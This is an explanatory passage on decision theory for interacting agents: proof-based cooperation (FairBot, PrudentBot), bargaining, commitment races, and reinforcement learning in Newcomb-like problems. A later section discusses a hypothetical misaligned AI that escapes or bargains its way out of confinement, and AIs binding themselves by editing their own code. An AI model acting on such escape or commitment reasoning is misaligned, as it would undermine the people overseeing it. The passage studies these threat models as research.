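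CDT fits the first comparison, EDT the second, and FDT comes closest to the third. In everyday decisions all three comparisons favour the same act, so people have never needed to distinguish them to judge whether a choice is good. On this view, once someone says which comparison they care about, only mathematical questions remain.

One reply is that early confusion doesn't show that there is nothing to discover. Before modern chemistry, people had several useful ways of classifying materials and might have concluded that none was best. Probability theory and expected utility have already replaced vaguer ideas about choice, and a better account of counterfactuals might do the same. But chemists could test a theory by checking its predictions and by using it to make things. The equivalent test for a decision theory is how well its followers do, and judging that again requires someone to choose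 a comparison.

The anti-realist view is plausible for the dispute over which act is rational in Newcomb's problem, where the parties agree about every payoff and probability. It offers less help to someone building an agent. Even after deciding which results to count, a designer has to work out how a predictor or a near-copy would behave if the agent's program gave a different answer, and nobody has a general method for doing that.

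## What happens when such agents reason about one another?

An agent can best predict how another program will respond to it when each can read the other's source code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues proved in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that two selfish programs can then cooperate in a single round of the game, even if they are not copies of each other. Nobody has a comparable result for agents that must agree on how to divide something. In such bargaining games, the better predictor can get the smaller share, and agents have a reason to make binding threats before they have thought them through.

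### Cooperation by proof

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. Each can expect the other to reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Many decision theorists doubt that having similar minds guarantees this.

Game theorists later replaced the assumption with a setup in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee both described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

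In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz generalized this idea as program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one while the other player's program stays the same. Two CliqueBots form such a pair. With the earlier payoffs (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects), they get 2 each, and a player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1. But the arrangement is fragile. Critch observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make CliqueBot defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

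A more flexible program might simulate its opponent to predict its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. FairBot avoids this by searching for a proof. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Löb's theorem determines which outcome occurs. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

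1. If A is provable, FairBot 2 finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.
4. Each FairBot finds its proof and cooperates.

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this. Löb's theorem makes an agent turn down $10 in the five-and-ten problem, but here it gives both agents the better result. The outcome depends on which proof the program looks for. By the same argument, a program that defected only if it found a proof that its opponent defects would defect against its own copy.

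The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, can even rely on different systems of logic. They also form a program equilibrium, because any program that replaces one of them either provably cooperates and gets at most 2, or faces a defector and gets at most 1. Researchers still use the result, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes a version of the proof.

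### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues disagree with people who would credit FairBot for this. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus "could" have mutated into something that put its host in hospital, but it hasn't. With suitable payoffs, the virus is a CooperateBot in a prisoner's dilemma, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate with it by spreading it.

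PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- in Peano arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The extra axiom lets PrudentBot recognise FairBot as a suitable partner for cooperation. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PrudentBot needs the axiom to rule out such a proof.

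The table shows the move that the program on the left makes against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

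PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party. If a program of this kind checked only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperated with FairBot, then FairBot would provably cooperate in return. The program couldn't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it would have to cooperate with both.

No program is the best possible, PrudentBot included, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against it alone. Even among programs that act only on proofs about behaviour, PrudentBot does badly against TrollBot, which cooperates with exactly those opponents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they haven't found a formal way to exclude it.

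### What the proof assumes

Barasz and colleagues say these results do not yet mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, but real agents may be unable to know that the code they read is the code that will run. The programs may also need impractically long computations. However, a FairBot that checks only proofs up to some large length still cooperates with its copy, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* develops the theory for agents with bounded resources.

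The work grew out of the search for alternatives to CDT and EDT, but it doesn't require such an alternative. Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a CDT agent that can choose which program to submit has an ordinary causal reason to submit one like FairBot, since the other program will read it and respond. Supporters of UDT and FDT can claim an advantage only where a CDT agent can't commit itself beforehand.

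### Splitting ten dollars

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players only need a way to trust each other. Other games have several good outcomes, and the players disagree about which is best. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of this kind that Slepnev proposed in 2011. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither gets anything.

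One player is a person, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the person perfectly. The person doesn't understand UDT in any detail, but has heard that it predicts people very well, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the best reply to 9.

Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor loses. Being unable to predict gives the person the advantage of moving first, though neither player sees the other's number. One objection is that this is a contest between two good predictors, since the person predicted the agent's reply correctly. But the person needed to know only one general fact about the agent, whereas the agent simulated a whole human mind and earned $1.

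The agent could instead adopt a policy of writing 5 whatever the person writes. If the person knew about the policy and believed it, their best reply would be 5. But a person who has already settled on 9 from a vague memory of what UDT is like will write 9 anyway, and both will get nothing. So the policy works only if the person's choice depends on it. The person has the same reason to write 9 without considering what the agent might do.

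Versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games leave the players with a bargaining problem, and Barasz and colleagues say that these versions give no insight into how to solve it. Bargaining is harder still in larger groups. For example, three agents who can read one another's code might have to divide a prize that they all lose unless a majority agrees on a split.

### Races to commit first

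Daniel Kokotajlo described the general danger in his 2019 essay *The Commitment Races problem*, which concerns agents that judge acts only by their expected consequences and ignore how the current situation came about. He calls such agents "bullies" because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In a game of chicken between two of them, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each wants to commit before the other does.

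"Before" here refers to how much an agent has worked out about the other when it commits, not necessarily to clock time. An agent will adapt to any commitment it already knows about, so it loses the race if it understands its opponent too well, as the UDT agent did against the person who wrote 9. Kokotajlo thinks this gives agents a strong incentive to become updateless early, which amounts to making a great many commitments at once. They would then commit while they still knew little about game theory or one another. Dai lists this among the open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*.

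The worst case is when both sides make commitments without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two respectable formulas for a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and agent B has no use for more than 50. Under the Nash solution, each gets 50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A gets about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If each agent has bound itself to the formula that favours it, together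 they demand about 117 units, and each regards the other as the aggressor.

Kokotajlo argues that even a highly intelligent system might make such a foolish commitment, because the pressure is to commit early, when the system may not yet be so wise. All the agents would benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each can gain by stopping first. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but they may be less rare among AIs. An AI might be able to make an irrevocable commitment by editing its own code and prove that it had done so, and people can seldom do either. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify studying it.

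Attempts to dismiss the problem have not gone well so far. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an agent can refuse to simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author added a warning about a potentially fatal flaw, and now thinks the proposal might only stop small clashes from escalating. DiGiovanni's analysis suggests why ignorance doesn't help. If two agents both avoid learning what the other demands, they are playing an ordinary game of chicken, in which each will be bold if it expects the other to swerve.

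### Trapped by mutual threats

Reasoning about one another can also leave two agents stuck in a bad outcome that neither demanded. Demski's explanation starts from the fact that real agents have limited time to think. A player with an hour to think about a game can simulate what both players would do after a second, a minute or ten minutes of thought. It can learn from these simulated games, so even a game played only once comes to resemble a repeated one.

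This is only partly good news. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move, because anyone who defects loses future cooperation. But according to the "folk theorem" of repeated games, almost any pattern of play can be stable if the players care enough about later rounds and each gets more than the others can hold it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects is sure of at least 1 per round, so any pattern that gives both players even slightly more than that can be stable.

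Demski's example is a strategy called X. A player following X cooperates 1% of the time if the other player's behaviour is consistent with X, and otherwise always defects. When both follow X, each gets an average of 1.01 per round. A player who stops following X faces constant defection and can get no more than 1 per round. So if each suspects at the start that the other is following X, both will follow it to get the 1% cooperation, though each could have had 2 per round.

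Each player is right that the other would respond to more generosity with total defection, and each player's belief in that threat makes the other's belief true. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has a similarly self-fulfilling belief. Demski therefore regards the trap as a problem about counterfactuals, since a good theory would have to stop agents from concluding that they must follow X.

Demski knows of ways to avoid such bad coordination, but they have drawbacks. One requires every player to have access to a "cooperative oracle", an imaginary device that the players consult about one another and that steers them towards outcomes good for all of them. Players can compute a more realistic version just by reasoning about one another, but others can exploit players that use it.

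### A few defectors in a crowd

Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists a problem that involves no threats. In it, most of a population follows UDT, a few members follow CDT, and nobody can tell them apart. Random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

If 10% of the agents follow CDT, a UDT agent reasons that the other UDT agents will make the same choice it does. If they all cooperate, each gets 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.8. This is more than the 1 each would get if they all defected, so they cooperate. A CDT agent defects and gets an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. With these payoffs, the CDT agents stay 1 point ahead as long as the UDT agents cooperate, which they do until CDT agents make up half the population.

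An agent that follows UDT can do no better than cooperate. But Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how well its followers do, and in this case CDT's followers do better. CDT would therefore spread if more successful agents left more descendants.

One reply is that the UDT agents could all defect whenever CDT agents are present, so nobody would have a reason to create them. But this deters only someone who responds to incentives. In a variant of the problem, a child who looks like everyone else is born into a population of cooperators with a random mutation that makes him follow CDT. No policy of theirs could have prevented the mutation, and he will live more comfortably than his neighbours. The advantage disappears if the agents can read one another's code, since a FairBot would defect against him.

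### Would a misaligned AI be kind to humans?

Some people think that agents following these theories cooperate, and so hope that a powerful AI with its own goals would spare humanity, perhaps leaving people a few stars as its side of a bargain. Soares thinks this hope rests on a misunderstanding, because an agent that follows FDT cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. It takes both of Newcomb's boxes if a stranger fills them regardless of what it will do, and it defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

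Soares applies this to an AI that wants only to make paperclips. In the example, people have locked it up and will release it if it promises them half of the universe it could reach. (Soares expects that a real one would escape, or that competition would push people into releasing it.) The AI has a reason to keep this promise only if people would not have released an AI that was going to break it. To release the AI only if it will keep its promise, they would need to understand its mind well enough to tell what it will do in the distant future.

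People who can't do this have to guess. They might put the chance that the AI will pay at 50%, expect a quarter of the universe on average, and let it out. But they would also release an AI that looked the same to them and planned to cheat, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as an honest one. They are like CooperateBot, and PrudentBot would defect against them too. Soares adds that anyone who understood an AI well enough to enforce the bargain could probably build one that shared human goals, and so wouldn't need to bargain.

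In another plan, people would commit to running many simulated copies of the AI in the future, if they survive, and to rewarding the copies that are generous. The AI would then be unsure whether it was a copy. Soares supposes that the reward is 1% of the universe. The AI could then expect about 0.51 of a universe's worth of paperclips in total if it gave up half the universe, compared with 1 if it took everything.

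One critic accepts all this for large shares, but argues that it doesn't rule out small ones. The critic thinks it fairly likely that a misaligned AI would use between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want, because that is so little of what it has, though it might also kill hundreds of millions of people while taking over. Soares estimates that a single star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of everything within reach. To keep even that for itself, the AI would have to be almost certain that giving it away would bring it nothing. Soares believes the AI could become that certain, because the evidence needed is equivalent to only about 80 coin tosses, and it could study exactly how people had failed to understand it.

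That answer is stronger against a bargain with the AI's makers than against trades with others elsewhere. Soares grants that kindly aliens might one day buy stored records of human minds from the AI. People in other branches of the universe, where alignment succeeded, might also offer to make some paperclips in their branches if the AI spares humans in ours. Soares expects such trades not to be worth making, partly because the survivors wouldn't know which of many possible goals to promote. A reader objected that many people would gladly give up most of a universe to insure themselves and their families, since they have little use for additional galaxies. In all these cases, the AI is generous because somebody who cares about humans gives it something in return.

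Another hope is that an updateless AI might choose its policy as though it didn't yet know whether it would be the AI or one of the humans, which would give it a reason to look after both. The reader who suggested this admits that it may be crazy. Nothing suggests that an AI would need to reason this way to become powerful, so its designers would probably have to build this reasoning in.

### Would capable agents at least avoid fighting?

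Fighting wastes resources, so there is always some settlement that both sides would have preferred. DiGiovanni argues that highly capable AI systems could still fail to find it, and that assuming otherwise confuses the result of a strategy with the reasons for choosing it. An agent has to choose without knowing everything about the other side, and a gamble can be worth taking even if it sometimes ends in disaster.

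In the ten-dollar game, for example, suppose each player thinks the other has a 60% chance of writing 1 and a 40% chance of writing 5. Given those beliefs, writing 5 is certain to earn $5, while writing 9 earns an average of 0.6 × $9 = $5.40. Both therefore write 9 and get nothing. Each chose the best strategy given its beliefs, so being better at calculating expected utility would not have helped.

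A popular remedy is to make a fair demand and turn down unfair ones just often enough to make them unprofitable. An agent that predicts the other player will write 9 could write 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise write 5. The greedy player then averages $4.95, slightly less than it would get by writing 5, and the agent still averages 55 cents. This policy is better than always giving in or always refusing, but it discourages greed only in players who take it into account. DiGiovanni sees no reason to be sure they will, since the agent itself has committed to its policy without taking theirs into account. Agents that follow the same decision theory may still model the situation differently, start from different beliefs and disagree about what is fair.

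DiGiovanni nevertheless thinks capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only to treating this as guaranteed. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) covers one approach to making such conflict less likely. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, both players in the ten-dollar game could add a clause to their programs: if the two numbers add up to more than 10 and the other program has the same clause, each takes $1. Two players who write 9 then get $1 each instead of nothing, without having to agree on what is fair. In more complicated games, finding out whether any such improvement exists may be hard. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives efficient methods for some cases and proves that others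 are computationally hard.

Agents may also refuse the renegotiation clause. It makes a clash between demands less harmful, so a player who expects it to apply may demand 9 instead of 5, and the other player can foresee this. An AI that has already bound itself never to renegotiate also can't add the clause later.

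## Can an agent learn the right counterfactuals from experience?

An agent that bargains, or that faces any of the predictors described so far, has to judge what would happen if it acted differently. It might be able to learn this by trying different actions. In reinforcement learning, a standard method of training AI systems, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour actions that have led to high rewards. If it plays Newcomb's problem a thousand times, it can learn which choice earns more money without being given a theory of counterfactuals.

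### What a reinforcement learner estimates

One common kind of learner keeps a number, Q(*a*), for each act *a* in each situation. After performing the act and receiving a reward *r*, it replaces the number with

(1 − *w*) × Q(*a*) + *w* × *r*,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. If *w* is 1/*n* the *n*th time it performs the act, Q(*a*) is the average reward that has followed that act. (In problems with several steps, the learner also adds an estimate of later rewards.) It usually takes the act with the highest number, but sometimes tries another at random.

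Suppose Newcomb's predictor forecasts each individual act and is right 99% of the time. With the original sums, the learner gets an average of $990,000 when it takes one box and $11,000 when it takes both, so it learns to take one. Its averages estimate E(U | Act = *a*), the quantity that EDT maximises, and it can calculate them without a causal model. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports experiments of this kind, in which standard learners facing Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

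Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study a different predictor, which knows the probabilities with which the agent chooses each action but can't foresee which one it will take. They consider this more realistic for AI because a program can choose effectively at random while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

In their version, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, that box is full with probability *p*. One-boxing pays 10*p* on average, and two-boxing pays 10*p* + 5. The agent finds two-boxing better by 5 whatever *p* is, so it takes both boxes more often. This lowers *p*, so the opaque box is full less often. The agent ends up taking both boxes every time and getting 5 a round, though it could have had 10 by always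 taking only the opaque box.

The average reward from the whole policy is

*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*,

which rises with *p*. The learner never estimates this quantity. It compares acts under its current policy, and misses the effect of the policy on the predictor. Random exploration misled the would-be security guard in the same way. EDT gives an agent that knows *p* the same bad advice, because its act then tells it nothing more about the forecast.

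Bell and colleagues think such situations are common when AI systems deal with people. Suppose engineers test a driverless car by letting it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, and careful driving gets good results. But if a whole fleet always drives carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of its cars, and its journeys take longer. Drivers have reportedly taken advantage of cautious driverless cars in this way.

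### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues extend Jeffrey's idea of ratifiable acts to policies. A policy is ratifiable if every act it might select has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy.

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one under which no other act has a higher expected reward than the acts the policy chooses. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually almost always takes the act it values most, and that its estimates become accurate for whatever policy it settles on. If some other act had a higher expected reward under that policy, the learner would eventually detect this and change its behaviour.

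| Problem | Ratifiable policies | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with forecasts of probabilities | Always take both boxes | Always take one box |
| Death in Damascus | Choose each city half the time | The same |
| Coordination game | Always A; always B; A one third of the time | Always A |

In the coordination game, the agent and another player each choose A or B, and the other player chooses with the same probabilities as the agent. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A learner that starts out mostly choosing B finds that choosing A earns it almost nothing, so it can get stuck choosing B, for 1 a round.

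A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the environment's responses change continuously with the agent's probabilities, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, a learner that takes the best-looking act except for rare experiments can't settle, because it never divides its choices evenly between Damascus and Aleppo. It can do better if it gives better-looking acts a higher probability and becomes decisive only gradually. In simulations of a version where Aleppo is safer, such learners, if they became decisive slowly enough, reliably found the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time.

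Even that method fails in some problems. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time, but learning drives the agent away from that policy whenever it gets close. They prove that the learner almost surely never settles. They also simulate rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the agent's own probabilities, with losses ten times as large as wins, and the learners switch between moves in ever longer cycles. They conjecture that these cycles never end.

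The theorem need not hold for a learner that stops experimenting. Such a learner may keep taking one box in Newcomb's problem and get the larger reward, but only because it no longer has an accurate estimate of what taking both would pay under its current policy.

### Scoring policies instead of acts

A learner could instead estimate the average reward from each policy. In Newcomb's problem, it would then find that always taking one box gives an average reward of 10 and always taking both gives 5.

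The difference also matters in a repeated counterfactual mugging. A learner that scores acts after seeing tails finds that paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it learns to refuse. A learner that scores policies across both heads and tails finds that paying earns $4,950 more on average than refusing. Whether a learner updates on its observation or follows an earlier plan therefore depends on which rewards it averages.

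Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners that score policies tend towards the best one they consider. They are unsure how practical this is, because there are far more policies than acts and the learner has to follow each policy it tests long enough to see how others respond. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) propose testing agents in many environments that can simulate them and respond to what they would do. They argue that an agent has to reflect on itself to do well across these environments.

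### Planning for the worst case

An agent can't try every policy, so it also needs hypotheses that predict the results of those it hasn't tried. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and updates them as it observes the world. The strongest guarantees for such a learner assume that one of its hypotheses is true, which is called realizability. An embedded agent can hardly satisfy this assumption, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated.

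Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, attempts to avoid the assumption. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced it as a framework both for worlds outside an agent's hypotheses and for worlds that can simulate what the agent will do. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can predict objects well but people only roughly. The robot's hypothesis can assign definite probabilities to what happens when the robot pushes a cup, while allowing a range of distributions for what a person does next.

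The agent values a policy by its worst-case expectation. If Ψ is the set of distributions and *f* is the reward, this is

E_Ψ(*f*) = min E_μ(*f*),

where the minimum runs over all the distributions μ in Ψ. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest value. It can still use ordinary probabilities where it has them, for instance by giving one set a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3. It takes the worst case only over what it can't assign probabilities to, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

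The set can depend on the agent's policy, so a hypothesis can describe a predictor. Suppose an agent knows only that Newcomb's predictor is between 90% and 99% accurate. The worst case for taking one box is 90% accuracy, with an expected payoff of $900,000, and the worst case for taking both is 99% accuracy, with an expected payoff of $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

One-boxing here depends on both the agent's pessimism and the hypothesis's link between policy and forecast. If the hypothesis allowed the opaque box to be empty whatever the agent's policy, one-boxing would guarantee nothing and two-boxing would guarantee $1,000, so the agent would take both boxes.

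An agent that plans for the worst case also needs an unusual way to update. Suppose a light will turn red or green with equal probability. On green, the agent can gamble or take a sure 4. It has two distributions in its set, with these payoffs:

| | Red | Green, gamble | Green, sure thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Second distribution | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Before the light changes, a plan to gamble is worth 5 under either distribution. A plan to take the guaranteed payoff is worth 7 under the first but only 2 under the second, so gambling has the better worst case. Once the light is green, an agent that considered only what could still happen would take the guaranteed 4, because the gamble might yield nothing.

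An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this reversal by recording what each distribution would have given it on red. It carries forward 5 for the first distribution and nothing for the second, and adds these amounts when it compares its options. Gambling still has a worst case of 5 and the sure thing has a worst case of 2, so the agent sticks to its plan. UDT likewise keeps counting branches that an observation has ruled out. Diffractor says in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to an implementation of UDT.

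### Experiments with infra-Bayesian learners

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first proof-of-concept learner of this kind. It handles problems with a single situation and finitely many outcomes. Most of their tests use bandits, which are choices between slot machines, or "arms", that pay out with different probabilities. In four ordinary two-armed bandits, an infra-Bayesian agent with only one distribution in its set behaved exactly like a Bayesian one, as the theory predicts.

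In another bandit, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the reward probabilities each round. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents it was compared with started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, which could lead them to pull arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all the permitted probabilities equally likely would also pull arm 2.

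In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses its probability of taking one box, and the predictor responds to that probability. The agent followed the best policy, taking one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. With the same information, any agent that chose the policy π with the highest expected utility, E(U | π), would have done as well.

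The agent does learn in the last experiment, the trap bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse possibility. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in.

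| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. Caution reduces reward when most worlds are safe. A regret of 39.6 is equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts on it. With the wrong prior, this barely helped, and the catastrophe rate was still 64.5%.

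Infra-Bayesianism was designed for agents whose hypotheses leave out the truth, and these experiments don't test that case. The misinformed Bayesian agent includes risky worlds among its hypotheses but thinks them unlikely. None of the experiments requires the agent to discover how a predictor works or to plan several steps ahead.

Appel and Kosoy study how fast such agents could learn. In their setting, the agent makes a decision every round, and the environment may respond with any distribution the true hypothesis allows, taking into account everything that has happened so far. They measure regret after *T* rounds against *T* times the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. Their main tool extends the "decision-estimation coefficient", a measure of how much reward an agent may have to give up while it can't yet tell its hypotheses apart.

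This measure identifies the classes of hypotheses for which regret can grow more slowly than some power of *T* below 1, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In one standard setting, their bound grows with the square root of *T*, whereas an earlier bound grew with *T* to the power of two thirds. Ignoring other factors, their bound is 1,000 after a million rounds and the earlier one is 10,000. Their algorithm forms its beliefs by imitating a prediction market, much as logical induction does, but they don't show how to run it efficiently.

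A "decision" here can be a policy for a whole series of acts, so a hypothesis can describe someone who responds to the policy. The agent can then learn which of its hypotheses to rely on. But the strength of the guarantee depends on those hypotheses. If the only true hypothesis allows any outcome, an agent can satisfy the guarantee while earning very little.

### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and try to make realizability possible for embedded agents. They extend AIXI, the ideal agent that can't exist in any of the environments it considers. Their agent's hypotheses are whole universes, which determine both its actions and its observations. The agent evaluates an act using a form of EDT: it gives more weight to universes where it performs that act and estimates how well it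 would do in them. It must always give every act a nonzero probability to avoid dividing by zero.

Their main theorem about games assumes that each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, with all the agents in it. If the agents play the same game forever and see one another's moves, their predictions become accurate and their play approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An agent can treat its own move as evidence about what similar agents will do, so the equilibrium can include cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

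But cooperation isn't guaranteed. In one example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. The payoffs are again 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. Each agent starts with a probability *c* that the other is its exact copy, and assumes that if not, the other's policy is drawn independently from a known set. Cooperating is better once an agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

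Suppose both agents begin by defecting, and let *m* be the probability that a policy drawn from the stock would have defected in every round so far. A copy would certainly have matched the agent's moves, and a stranger would have matched them with probability *m*. The odds that the other agent is a copy are therefore *c* to (1 − *c*)*m*, and the agents cooperate once *c* is greater than (1 − *c*)*m*. If a quarter of the stock always defects against a defector, *m* never falls below 0.25. With *c* = 0.3, the agents start to cooperate when *m* drops below about 0.43, and they continue to cooperate from then on. With *c* = 0.1, they defect forever, because *m* would have to drop below about 0.11 for them to cooperate.

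Meulemans and colleagues argue that *c* should be high because a universe with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents. This may be a good reason, but the agents didn't learn it from experience. When they first cooperate, they have seen only mutual defection, so each agent's expectation that the other will cooperate comes from its prior.

The agents also can't learn from experience why their moves match. Meulemans and colleagues describe another agent, which thinks its environment may copy whatever it does. It learns to cooperate under the same conditions, but for the wrong reason, since its move doesn't cause the other player's. Nothing it observes will correct this mistake, because the moves would match whether or not one caused the other.

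In more general problems, where agents also have to learn their rewards, almost any behaviour can persist. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its routine would be disastrous, and so never depart from it and never find out whether the belief is true. The agent in the five-and-ten problem turned down the $10 because of a similar belief. More active exploration could correct such beliefs, but it could also disable the agent, and they leave safe exploration as an open problem.

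They present their theory as a way to get the cooperation that FDT is meant to produce, without logical counterfactuals. The theory avoids supposing that a known program gave a different answer, because the agent is uncertain which program it is. But it is still far from practical. The ideal agents are uncomputable, and their predictions of each other are consistent only because they all consult the same imaginary oracle. A practical version would probably violate the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.

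### What learning presupposes

If a predictor behaves consistently and the agent can play many rounds, the agent can measure how well each policy performs without anyone understanding how the predictor works. This is enough for a designer who expects the same problem to recur. For a choice that comes only once, experience helps only if the agent has learned from relevantly similar cases, and the agent then needs some account of which similarities matter.

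The agent also has to survive its mistakes. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) attributes the difficulty of learning by acting to traps, mistakes that an agent can't undo. It proves that a single policy can eventually do as well as possible in every environment on a list, if those environments let the agent recover well enough from its errors. Parfit's hitchhiker can't recover, because if he experiments with being someone who wouldn't pay, the driver leaves him in the desert.

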